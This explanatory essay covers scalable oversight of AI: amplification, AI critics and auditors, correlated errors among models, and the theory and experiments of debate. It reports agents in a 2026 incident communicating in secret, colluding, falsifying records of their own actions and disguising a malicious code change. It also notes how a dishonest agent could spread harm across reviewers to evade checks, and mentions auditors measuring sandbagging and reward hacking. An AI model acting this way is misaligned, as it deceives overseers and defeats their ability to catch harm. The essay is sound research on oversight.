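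Nobody in the tree has to read the whole plan. A person can often split a question about a hundred-page design without reading all of it, and the people further down look at smaller and smaller parts.

However, the trained model doesn't keep the tree. It may learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole, which Christiano and colleagues consider an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces can be very inefficient. But the reviewer can no longer trace a doubtful answer back to the helper who got it wrong.

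In a related method, helpers assist with judging instead of answering. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning a reward function from interaction with the user, then training an agent to maximise it. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), recursive reward modelling uses trained agents to help provide the feedback for training the next agent on a harder task. The first agent learns from human feedback alone. A hospital could train agents to compare tables and check drug codes, then have them help a reviewer score whole migration plans to train a planner. Because the planner learns from scores instead of copying answers, it could find plans that neither the reviewer nor the helpers would have thought of. It could also find plans that exploit the helpers' mistakes.

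### Which faults survive the split

Suppose the hospital has ten helpers who can each examine 40 steps as closely as the reviewer can. Together they cover the whole plan, so a harmful step that had a 10% chance of getting a close look is now certain to get one.

A fault that involves two steps is more likely to go unnoticed. If the helpers divide the steps at random, any two steps go to the same helper only about 10% of the time. Otherwise, two helpers each see a step that is harmless on its own and correctly report no problem. To cover every pair of steps, the hospital could cut the plan into 20 blocks of 20 steps and give each pair of blocks to a different helper, which would take 190 helpers. A similar arrangement for combinations of three steps would take about 4,500, and the helper who received the faulty combination would still have to notice the connection.

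Splitting the plan by subject usually takes less work. In Spokane, a helper asked to find everything that could change a patient's address would have had a reason to look at both the staff's corrections and the midnight update that undid them. But someone has to think to ask that question, and the reviewer knows less about the two systems than the agent does.

Dividing a plan among helpers also doesn't reveal missing steps. If the agent never tests the backup, the omission won't appear as a fault in any helper's step. VA's tests of its drug data had a similar gap, and a helper who reviewed only the existing tests could have approved all of them.

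A dishonest agent that knows how the hospital divides its plans could deliberately spread the harm over steps that go to different helpers.

### Whether hard judgments split into easy ones

Amplification works only if a person can coordinate several copies of a model so that they do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. The overseer can ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks. The question about usefulness splits into questions about which passengers each design serves and how often delays will occur. Combining the answers takes value judgments, such as how much risk to accept, and the model is supposed to learn these from the human.

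They argue that this is realistic because human organisations often do much better than individuals, and because copies of a model are easier to coordinate than people. The copies can work one after another, and they don't have to work efficiently. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them, and the next round can start from a better model.

That is a reasonable argument for transit designs, which planners already assess in parts. It is weaker for skills like the radiologist's, because she may not be able to tell helpers what to look for, and a pattern across a whole X-ray may disappear when she cuts the image into squares. A 10% improvement is also more useful in training than in approving a plan, because training can repeat the improvement many times, while the reviewer has to decide about this migration with the helpers available now.

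### How errors add up

Suppose 400 helpers each judge one step, 20 coordinators each combine 20 of the helpers' reports, and the reviewer combines the coordinators' summaries, for a total of 421 judgments. Suppose also that each judgment is right 99% of the time, independently of the others.

Some questions need every judgment to be right. For example, an estimate of how long the pharmacy will be without its records could depend on the duration of every step. The chance that all 421 judgments are right is 0.99⁴²¹, or about 1.5%.

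Individual errors matter much less when the goal is to find a harmful step. If exactly one step is harmful, the tree catches it as long as that step's helper, the coordinator above them and the reviewer all judge it correctly. The probability of that is 0.99³, or about 97%. The other helpers will raise about four false alarms, and the reviewer has time to examine those steps closely.

But the 97% holds only if helpers recognise harmful steps as reliably as harmless ones. If a helper recognises only half of the harmful steps, the chance of catching this one falls to 49%, however careful everyone above the helper is.

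In the toy experiments, accuracy also fell slightly with each level of splitting, because a correct answer at one level required several correct answers at the level below. The program that split the questions could stop some errors by returning a question mark when the replies contradicted each other. Similarly, a coordinator at the hospital could send contradictory reports back to be rechecked.

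### AI critics

A critic is a helper that points out flaws in someone else's work. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries, and found that people who read the criticisms noticed more flaws. The same year, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could consult an unreliable language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues trained a critic that caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers, though it also reported bugs that didn't exist.

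A critic's report may be too hard for the overseer to judge. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether adding a critique of the critique helps. They gave 32 college graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some participants answered the questions directly. Others read two people's answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. A further group read two of these critiques along with the original answers, and so on.

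| What the participant did | Correct in mathematics | Correct in English reading |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 66.3% | 49.1% |
| Judged two answers | 82.5% | 58.1% |
| Judged two critiques | 90.6% | 60.9% |
| Judged two critiques of critiques | 93.8% | 67.2% |

The participants at the top benefited from more total work, so Wen and colleagues compared them with a majority vote among seven people who had answered separately. The vote was correct 85.9% of the time in mathematics and 57.0% in English, so the critiques added something beyond extra opinions. With only 64 questions in each test, each question was worth 1.6 percentage points.

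The gains were smaller when people judged an AI that was better than they were. On harder mathematics questions, participants alone scored 43.8% and the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 63.3%. Participants who read two of the model's answers scored 68.8%, and those who also read two of its critiques scored 70.3%. With another level of critiques, the score fell to 65.6%. Wen and colleagues had removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, so the experiment doesn't cover cases where a reviewer has only wrong answers to choose from.

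The same procedure mostly failed when AI models did all the judging. Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer 55.5% of the time when one of the two answers it judged was right, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong.

Those models are far behind current ones. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on records of AI agents' work that human reviewers had labelled. The best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging when set to raise false alarms on 5% of the harmless records. Catching almost every case meant accepting many more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but don't yet seem good enough where missing one case would be serious. Two of the newest models they tried, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review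 the records.

An auditor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and catches 80% of harmful ones would raise about 20 false alarms on the hospital's plan and have a 20% chance of missing a single harmful step. The hospital could use three auditors and investigate any step that at least one of them flags. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the harmful step only 0.8% of the time, but they would raise about 57 false alarms, more than the reviewer has time to examine. If the three auditors always made the same mistakes, they would still miss the harmful step 20% of the time.

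### Helpers that make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the researchers adjusted for this with the formula

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

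where the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach. For example, if two models each answer 90% of two-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also takes into account how much probability each model gives to each option.

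Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Differences in question difficulty explained little of the trend. The tests used only multiple-choice questions, and the researchers don't know why the trend exists. The trend is still a problem for an overseer who replaces weak helpers with strong ones, because although each helper makes fewer mistakes, a second helper is less likely to catch them.

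*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. In one set of answers from 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Using models from different companies helped only a little, because accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

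Shared mistakes also distort a helper's judgment of other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A hospital whose helpers are weaker than the agent might therefore reject some of the agent's best steps. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy.

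Even a different kind of AI judge may not fix this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with other systems built to make judgments and finds that the two kinds make correlated errors, even in their more expensive versions. Some of these apparent errors may come from disagreements among the human raters whose scores were treated as correct.

### Whether the helpers are honest

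Copies of one model are likely to share its aims as well as its mistakes. If the hospital is 98% sure that the agent is honest and uses copies of it as helpers, there may be a 2% chance that all of them are dishonest, however many copies it uses. A weaker model that the hospital has better reason to trust might be a safer helper, if the reviewer can make each part of the check easy enough for it. The helpers' incentive to find faults also matters, and debate tries to create one by rewarding AI systems for opposing each other.

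Christiano and colleagues expected copies of a model to avoid the politics and conflicting interests of human teams, since training teaches each copy only to solve the problem it receives. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 casts doubt on this. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

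*An overview of 11 proposals* describes a safeguard for amplification in which the human and the current helpers inspect the model itself whenever training changes it. This requires a way to see what the model has learned, and the helpers also have to be honest.

### How METR read 1,300 transcripts

METR needed AI helpers to investigate the incident. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the agents had behaved and reasoned. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The team gave most of the reading to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

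The readers often worked in a hierarchy, with AI agents managing nested groups of other agents. The team ran twelve searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections, picked out relevant entries, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then studied the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read these write-ups and checked selected passages themselves.

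Even the write-ups were too much for three people. They came to well over a thousand pages, were often hard to understand, and often didn't highlight the most important findings. For several of the searches, the investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis.

They also found serious errors, some of them late. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. A later search specifically for tampering found at least 96 transcripts with such falsifications, but missed others, including one that the investigators knew about.

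METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-sounding description, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The team then asked a second AI reader, using the same model, to review the case. It made the account worse by saying that the first reader might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change.

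The investigators had more success with checks that had a definite answer. To test whether they had all the relevant transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and had an AI reader look for the action that produced each one. An early version of this test showed that their first set of about 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the activity, and OpenAI then supplied many more. In the larger set, the reader found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely source for six of the other seven. It is easy to confirm that a message came from a particular line of a transcript, but not that the agents rarely tried to deceive people.

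The investigators also had to reconstruct when each action happened. They tested their method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the surrounding ones. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI then supplied the true times of 20 other actions, and the team's estimates for those were within a few minutes.

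METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors. But people could not have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available, so without the AI readers they would have learned much less about the incident.

The checks gave little protection against a dishonest reader. GPT-5.6 Sol had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR worried that reading the transcripts might encourage it to side with those agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. Repeating part of the work with another company's model would have made a coordinated lie less likely, though both models might still have missed the same things.

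## Debate as a way to shorten the check

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that developers train two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge and reward the one the judge sides with. If one system defends a plan, the other can win only by finding something wrong with it and convincing the judge. A system that misses its opponent's deception is likely to lose, whereas METR's AI readers faced no penalty for overlooking a deception in a transcript.

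### Narrowing a dispute to one point

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and a second reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a software library, and claims that the library doesn't behave that way. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the organization running the program has a different version installed. A person can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without having read the change.

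The hospital's reviewer could use a second AI system in the same way. Suppose the second system objects that the migration will separate some patients from their allergy records. The agent replies that the plan merges duplicate records under the oldest patient number and then matches allergies by that number. The second system points out that some patients have two records created on the same day, so neither is the oldest. The reviewer can look up one of those patients and see what the plan would do with the two records.

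If each exchange splits the disputed claim into ten smaller ones, and the debaters argue further about only one of them, six exchanges narrow an argument with a million small parts to one. The judge then decides the whole debate on that part. This is fair only if an honest defender can answer every objection and an honest opponent can find the objection that matters. Most of the theory of debate is about when both conditions hold.

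### The PSPACE result

Suppose a judge wants to know whether White can force a win from some position in a board game. The game will last 60 more moves, with ten legal choices at each, so it could continue in 10⁶⁰ ways. White can't offer a short certificate, meaning evidence the judge could check quickly, because a winning strategy has to include a reply to every possible defence.

But the judge can ask two perfect players to finish the game. White will win if White can force a win, and otherwise Black will prevent it. The judge has to follow only one game of 60 moves and know the rules well enough to see who won.

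Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate can do this for every question in PSPACE, not just for board games, with a judge that can solve only problems in P. If a single AI system argued unopposed, the same judge could check only short certificates, and most computer scientists believe that many problems in PSPACE don't have them.

The result assumes perfect play. When a grandmaster beats a beginner from a lost position, the outcome reflects the players' skill more than the position, and a debate between imperfect AI systems could mislead a judge in the same way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) identifies the most demanding part of the assumption, which is that the opponent can determine which of the defender's sub-claims is false. This can take far more computation than making up the sub-claims did.

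### Reading 23 bits of a long calculation

A judge with limited time also needs to know how much of the debate to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the number of bits a judge must read to be sure of reaching the right answer. These bits may come from the question or from what the debaters write.

Their main technique is cross-examination. Take a calculation that consists of 2²⁰ gates, or about a million. Each gate combines two bits into one by a simple rule, such as "output 1 if both inputs are 1". The judge and both debaters know how the gates connect. One debater, whom theorists call Alice, claims that the final output is 0, and the other, Bob, claims that it is 1. The debate then has three steps:

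1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, Alice's value for it and the values of its two inputs. If the gate is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, she must have made an error at some gate, because a calculation in which every gate's value follows from its inputs gives the right output. The judge reads at most 23 bits, 20 to name one of the 2²⁰ gates and one for each of the three values. Doubling the number of gates adds only one bit, so a calculation with 2⁴⁰ gates, about a trillion, requires the judge to read at most 43.

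Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended this to every problem that a debate of practical length can decide. Alice writes out, step by step, what the judge would do after reading the whole debate, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The number of bits the judge then reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. This is close to the minimum, since a judge must read at least 20 bits when the answer depends on every bit of a question 2²⁰ bits long.

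The measure counts only the bits the judge reads. Alice still has to write down a million values, and the definition doesn't limit the length of the debate. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. This hardly matters for a million gates, because an ordinary computer can do the calculation in well under a second, and Bob can find Alice's error by repeating it. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, real systems may be unable to work out the values or find the wrong one. Having to read only a few bits then doesn't help the judge, who relies on Bob to point to the right place.

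There is also no exact rule for answering "is this step of the migration safe?", as there is for each gate. The later theory therefore uses a human judge instead of a rule. The debate ends in a small question, and the theory assumes the judge answers it correctly.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Beth Barnes found a problem that can arise with less powerful debaters when she ran debates between people at OpenAI. She and Christiano described it in 2020, and Irving, who had hired her, recounted this history in a June 2026 interview with the podcast and careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

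Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. She changed the rules each time dishonest debaters found a way to win, but there was one strategy she couldn't stop. The dishonest debater would give a complicated argument with many parts. The argument was wrong, but neither debater knew where. The honest debater could say only that there must be a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one would reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point it out. An honest debater facing a baseless objection would say the same thing, so the judge couldn't tell from the reply which debater was honest.

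This is an obfuscated argument, and it can arise even when the original question is easy. Suppose N is the product of two secret prime numbers, each several hundred digits long, and Alice claims that N is prime. A computer can quickly test whether a number is prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that she is wrong. Alice supports her claim by splitting the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges and asserting that each range contains no divisor of N. Exactly one of these assertions is false. To find it, Bob would have to narrow down a factor of N, and no published method can do that in a reasonable time for numbers this large. If he guesses, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Alice can then split the range he picks into 1,000 smaller ones, and he has to guess again.

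Alice doesn't know which assertion is false either, so a judge who could read her mind still couldn't identify it. She only needs to know that Bob is unlikely to find it.

In this example, Bob could tell the judge about the quick test. The judge would then have two arguments with opposite conclusions and no obvious flaw in either, which is roughly the position of the judge in Barnes's debates.

An AI system may be good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence against it, even when the evidence against it should decide the matter. Irving thinks any method of scalable oversight could run into this problem with AI systems too capable for people to supervise reliably. Amplification has it too, since a helper who cannot find the false assertion will report that all 1,000 assertions look fine.

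### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. She can no longer assert that an enormous range contains no divisor and leave the details for later. To support the claim about N step by step, she would have to cover every possible divisor, which would take longer than the age of the universe. An honest debater with ordinary computing power can win under this rule.

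Li and colleagues note that the method can reduce the judge's part to a single question, but the debaters have to do the rest of the work. If an argument splits into 99 parts, each part into 99 more, and each of those into 99 again, it ends in 970,299 small claims, and Alice has to write out every one. In the software example, she would have to document how and why each piece of the program works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. An ordinary debate avoids nearly all of that writing because the debaters expand only the parts they disagree about.

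The hospital could use this method for the parts of the plan that are calculations. An agent can write out a field-by-field comparison of two million patient records, but it would have more trouble writing out why one order of steps is less likely to fail than another, especially if its preference comes from a learned sense of which migrations go wrong.

### Putting probabilities on the sub-claims

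Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, still has Alice, the prover, split her claim into sub-claims, but it changes Bob's task. Bob, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true. Alice must then pick one and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If she can't find a probability that is clearly wrong, Bob wins.

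Bob can now answer Alice's argument about the 1,000 ranges by saying that N is not prime and giving each of her assertions a 99.9% chance of being true. His estimates are consistent, because exactly one of the 1,000 assertions is false. To show that one of the estimates is badly wrong, Alice would have to know which range contains the divisor. She doesn't, so she loses. A flaw that nobody can find now hurts the side that made the flawed argument, instead of helping it as it did under the old rules.

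Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. Their proof constructs Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, so her strategy has to be fixed before his. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions. That is enough for training, where the aim is to make honesty the better strategy in the long run, but it is less reassuring for a hospital with one plan to approve.

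The method also rejects some honest arguments. Suppose N really is prime, and Alice supports the claim with the same 1,000 ranges. Bob again gives each assertion 99.9%. Each estimate is now too low by a tenth of a percentage point, an error too small for Alice to show. Together, those small doubts are enough to defeat her claim.

To win, Alice needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. The Miller–Rabin test gives her one for showing that a number N is prime. The test chooses a number at random and does a quick calculation with it and N. A prime N passes for every choice, while an odd N that isn't prime fails for at least three quarters of them. Alice can run the test with 99 random numbers and report that N passed every time. Bob may lower each estimate slightly, but it will still be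 clear that N passed most of the tests, and a number that isn't prime would almost certainly have failed most of them.

Some true claims may have no stable argument that anyone can find. The method rejects these claims because it can't distinguish them from false ones whose supporting arguments are equally unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this an error on the side of safety, since instability can lead the overseer to reject a good plan but won't help a bad one pass.

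The original definition of stability contained a mistake that invalidated the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and repaired the proof in a revision dated July 2026. Irving, who had helped design the method, said in a June 2026 interview that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

### Penalising fragile arguments

Chen, Li and Xun then published a simpler method with Brown-Cohen in October 2026. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states which of them are true. Bob can either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, in which case she loses immediately, or pick a sub-claim at random and continue the debate there. After a set number of rounds, a person judges the sub-claim that remains.

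Li and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent that has done social science research. Alice claims that one of the agent's statistical assumptions is justified. The judge would accept this if most of the published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because picking one of the 66 at random gives him at least a 17/66 chance of finding a false sub-claim, slightly better than 1 in 4.

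Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. If she is wrong about even one, she loses the majority. Checking one of the 50 at random might then have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the error. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure there was none, but the rules let him object to the argument without checking any.

To decide which arguments are too fragile, Li and colleagues use a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Give every sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total that makes this possible:

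ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q)

When Alice claims 66 papers, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. When she claims 50, a single error is enough, so each gets a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. If a conclusion requires all q of its sub-claims to be true, ρ is q. Alice's argument from 1,000 ranges has a sensitivity of 1,000, while the argument from 99 Miller–Rabin tests has a sensitivity of 99/50, or about 2.

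Bob also uses the weights to choose a sub-claim, picking sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the conclusion is false, Alice's errors have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Bob needs no knowledge of the subject to find errors this way.

The sub-claim he picks may still be too large for a person to judge, such as whether a certain paper is correct. Alice then splits that claim too, and the chance that the debate is still following a lie shrinks by another factor of ρ. After d rounds, that chance is at least 1/ρᵈ. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, the lower bound is 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. Each debate ends in one question for the judge, so a reviewer with time for 40 questions could hold 40 debates about the same claim.

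| Rounds of splitting | Least chance that one debate exposes a false claim | Least chance that 40 debates do | Small claims in the full argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | over 99.9% | 99 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 92% | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 47% | 970,299 |

To raise the last chance to 95%, the reviewer would need 191 debates. That is a lot for one claim, but far fewer than the 970,299 judgments needed to check the whole argument.

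The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Bob's strategy also works whatever Alice does, whereas in prover-estimator debate it depends on her strategy. Li and colleagues expect this to make the debaters much easier to train.

Alice must still be able to find the correct answers to her own sub-claims. Irving explains why theories that rely on stability need this condition. Mathematicians can restate a problem so that there is always plenty of independent evidence for the answer, which would make any argument look stable. But the restated sub-claims would be useless in a debate if Alice couldn't answer them.

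### What fine margins cost

Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better than theirs if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ. A checker whose chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is at most ε must then ask at least

(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

questions. This holds even if Bob is honest and the checker can see the whole structure of the argument. A checker that asks fewer questions will probably miss some set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if they were different. It therefore can't tell a world in which the conclusion is true from one in which it is false.

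For three rounds with a sensitivity of 4, a checker that is right 95% of the time has to ask at least 58 questions. If every claim depends on 50 papers out of 99, the minimum is 112,500 questions. Any question that Bob has to settle by consulting human judgment counts too, so the hospital can't avoid these minimums by giving Bob the work.

Li and colleagues think people should distrust an argument that depends on fine margins when each of its parts rests on imprecise human judgment. That seems right for the 99 papers, because someone unsure how to classify a few of them has no good reason to believe in a majority of one. But some important conclusions are inherently fragile. "None of the 400 steps in this plan is harmful" is false if even one step is harmful, so its sensitivity is 400. If Bob has no idea where the harmful step is, picking 40 different steps at random gives him a 10% chance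 of finding it, the same chance the hospital's reviewer had without him. For a claim like this, debate shortens the check only if Bob is capable enough to find the harmful step himself.

The hospital could ask the agent to defend a less fragile claim. For example, "we will be able to recover every patient record" is true if the migration preserves the records, if the archive copy works, or if the old servers are still running. The claim is false only if all three fail, so its sensitivity is 1. Bob can dispute whichever is easiest to check, and the reviewer might settle the debate by restoring the archive on a spare machine. The agent would have to write the fallbacks into the plan, and they wouldn't protect a patient who receives the wrong drug before anyone notices a missing record.

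The lower bound would not apply if a method could use more than the judge's answers. In some classical results on interactive proofs, the checker becomes much more powerful by knowing the program that produces the answers. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for people, because it would require reading the code behind human judgment. They leave open whether Bob could do better by exploiting the limits of Alice's computing power.

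### When the judge gets the small question wrong

These theorems treat the judge's answer to the final question as the truth. They show that a debate leads to the conclusion the judge would have reached by answering every small question in the full argument. If that exhaustive check would have gone wrong, the debate can go wrong too. For example, a debate about an X-ray might end with the question of whether one faint line is a fracture. If the judge is a patient who can't recognise fractures, narrowing the debate to that line doesn't help them answer correctly.

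Debate can still work if the judge makes occasional random mistakes, but it takes more debates. Suppose the judge gets 1% of the small questions wrong, and the hospital holds 191 debates of three rounds each. If the hospital rejected the plan whenever Alice lost once, it would reject an honest Alice's plan about 85% of the time, so it would have to count her losses instead. An honest Alice would lose about 1% of the debates, and a dishonest one could keep her losses down to about 2.5%. To tell those rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way, the hospital would need roughly 750 debates.

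Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with, because Alice decides how to split her claim and can steer the debate towards questions that the judge tends to get wrong. A judge who is right about 99% of ordinary questions may do much worse on the ones Alice picks. *Confirmation bias* (2026) warns that human evaluators' biases can produce this kind of error. Irving described a similar effect in Go in his interview with 80,000 Hours. A program trained only to beat one weak opponent learns bad moves that work against that opponent, and strong players then beat it easily. Debaters trained in front of a judge with fixed blind spots could likewise become good at exploiting them and worse at arguing honestly.

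Yudkowsky's story of the essay contest where the judges keep rewarding reassuring essays is an objection of this kind, and a cleverer way of splitting arguments would not answer it. He and Irving debated for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by suggesting that superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

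They are closer on how much anyone has shown so far. Irving said in June that nobody could yet prove that scalable oversight would work, even in a simplified mathematical model of superintelligent AI, and that the time to slow AI development had already passed. Li and colleagues published their protocol four months later, with proofs, but the proofs assume that the judge is never wrong about the last question.

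*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tries to relax that assumption. It assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. In the proposed debate, Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it, but Bob may also change some of the judge's answers. If Alice can win no matter which answers he changes, her argument should also withstand a similar number of real mistakes by the judge.

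This again favours arguments with some slack. Bob could overturn a majority of 50 papers out of 99 by changing one answer, but he would have to change 17 to overturn a majority of 66. The hospital would also need some evidence that ε is small for the questions that come up in its debates. The post recommends choosing assumptions about people that experiments can test, which would require psychologists as well as theorists.

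Using several judges is a more familiar remedy, but AI judges are prone to the shared errors Goel and colleagues found. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the majority of a nine-member panel was right 72% of the time, compared with the roughly 94% predicted by a model that assumed independent errors. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some questions were hard for all the judges, but this explained only a small part of the gap.

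Choosing a more varied panel may not be enough. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how often AI judges err together, on a scale from 0 (independently) to 1 (always). Panels of a single Qwen3 model scored between 0.94 and 0.97, so extra votes added almost nothing. Panels of models from different families also did worse than independent judges would have, at least when every judge received the same instructions. The hospital might get more from pairing its database specialist with a judge who has different training, such as a pharmacist, than from adding eight more database specialists.

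## What experiments on debate have found

Researchers test how well debate works with real judges by staging debates about questions whose answers they already know and counting how often the judge picks the right side.

In the early experiments, debate worked best when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. In the usual set-up, which Julian Michael describes in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can show the judge certified quotes from it. The judge has to choose between two answers without having read the story. The standard comparison is consultancy, in which a single expert argues unopposed for an answer that is right half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and that more skilled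 debaters improved debate but made consultancy worse. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debates between strong AI models also helped weaker AI judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate still beat consultancy, but on these tasks it didn't consistently beat a judge who answered without help.

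A judge can easily check a certified quote, just as the hospital's reviewer can open a patient record to settle a dispute. When no evidence is hidden from the judge, the debaters can only point out what the judge has overlooked or misunderstood. The standard form of consultancy is also a weak competitor to debate, because half the time the consultant has to defend an answer it might not have chosen.

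### A critic that knows better than the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both of these advantages. The judge saw the whole problem, and no model had to argue against its own assessment. A strong model solved a problem and defended its solution. In the debates, but not the consultancies, a critic using the same strong model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles.

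The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of one score for recognising correct solutions and another for recognising incorrect ones. Each score is

F1 = 2h / (2h + a + m)

where h is the number of solutions the judge rightly put in that class, a is the number it wrongly put there, and m is the number it wrongly left out. Suppose 74 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100. It is right 74% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.43, because it scores zero for recognising incorrect solutions.

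| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from adding a critic | How often the judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
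| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

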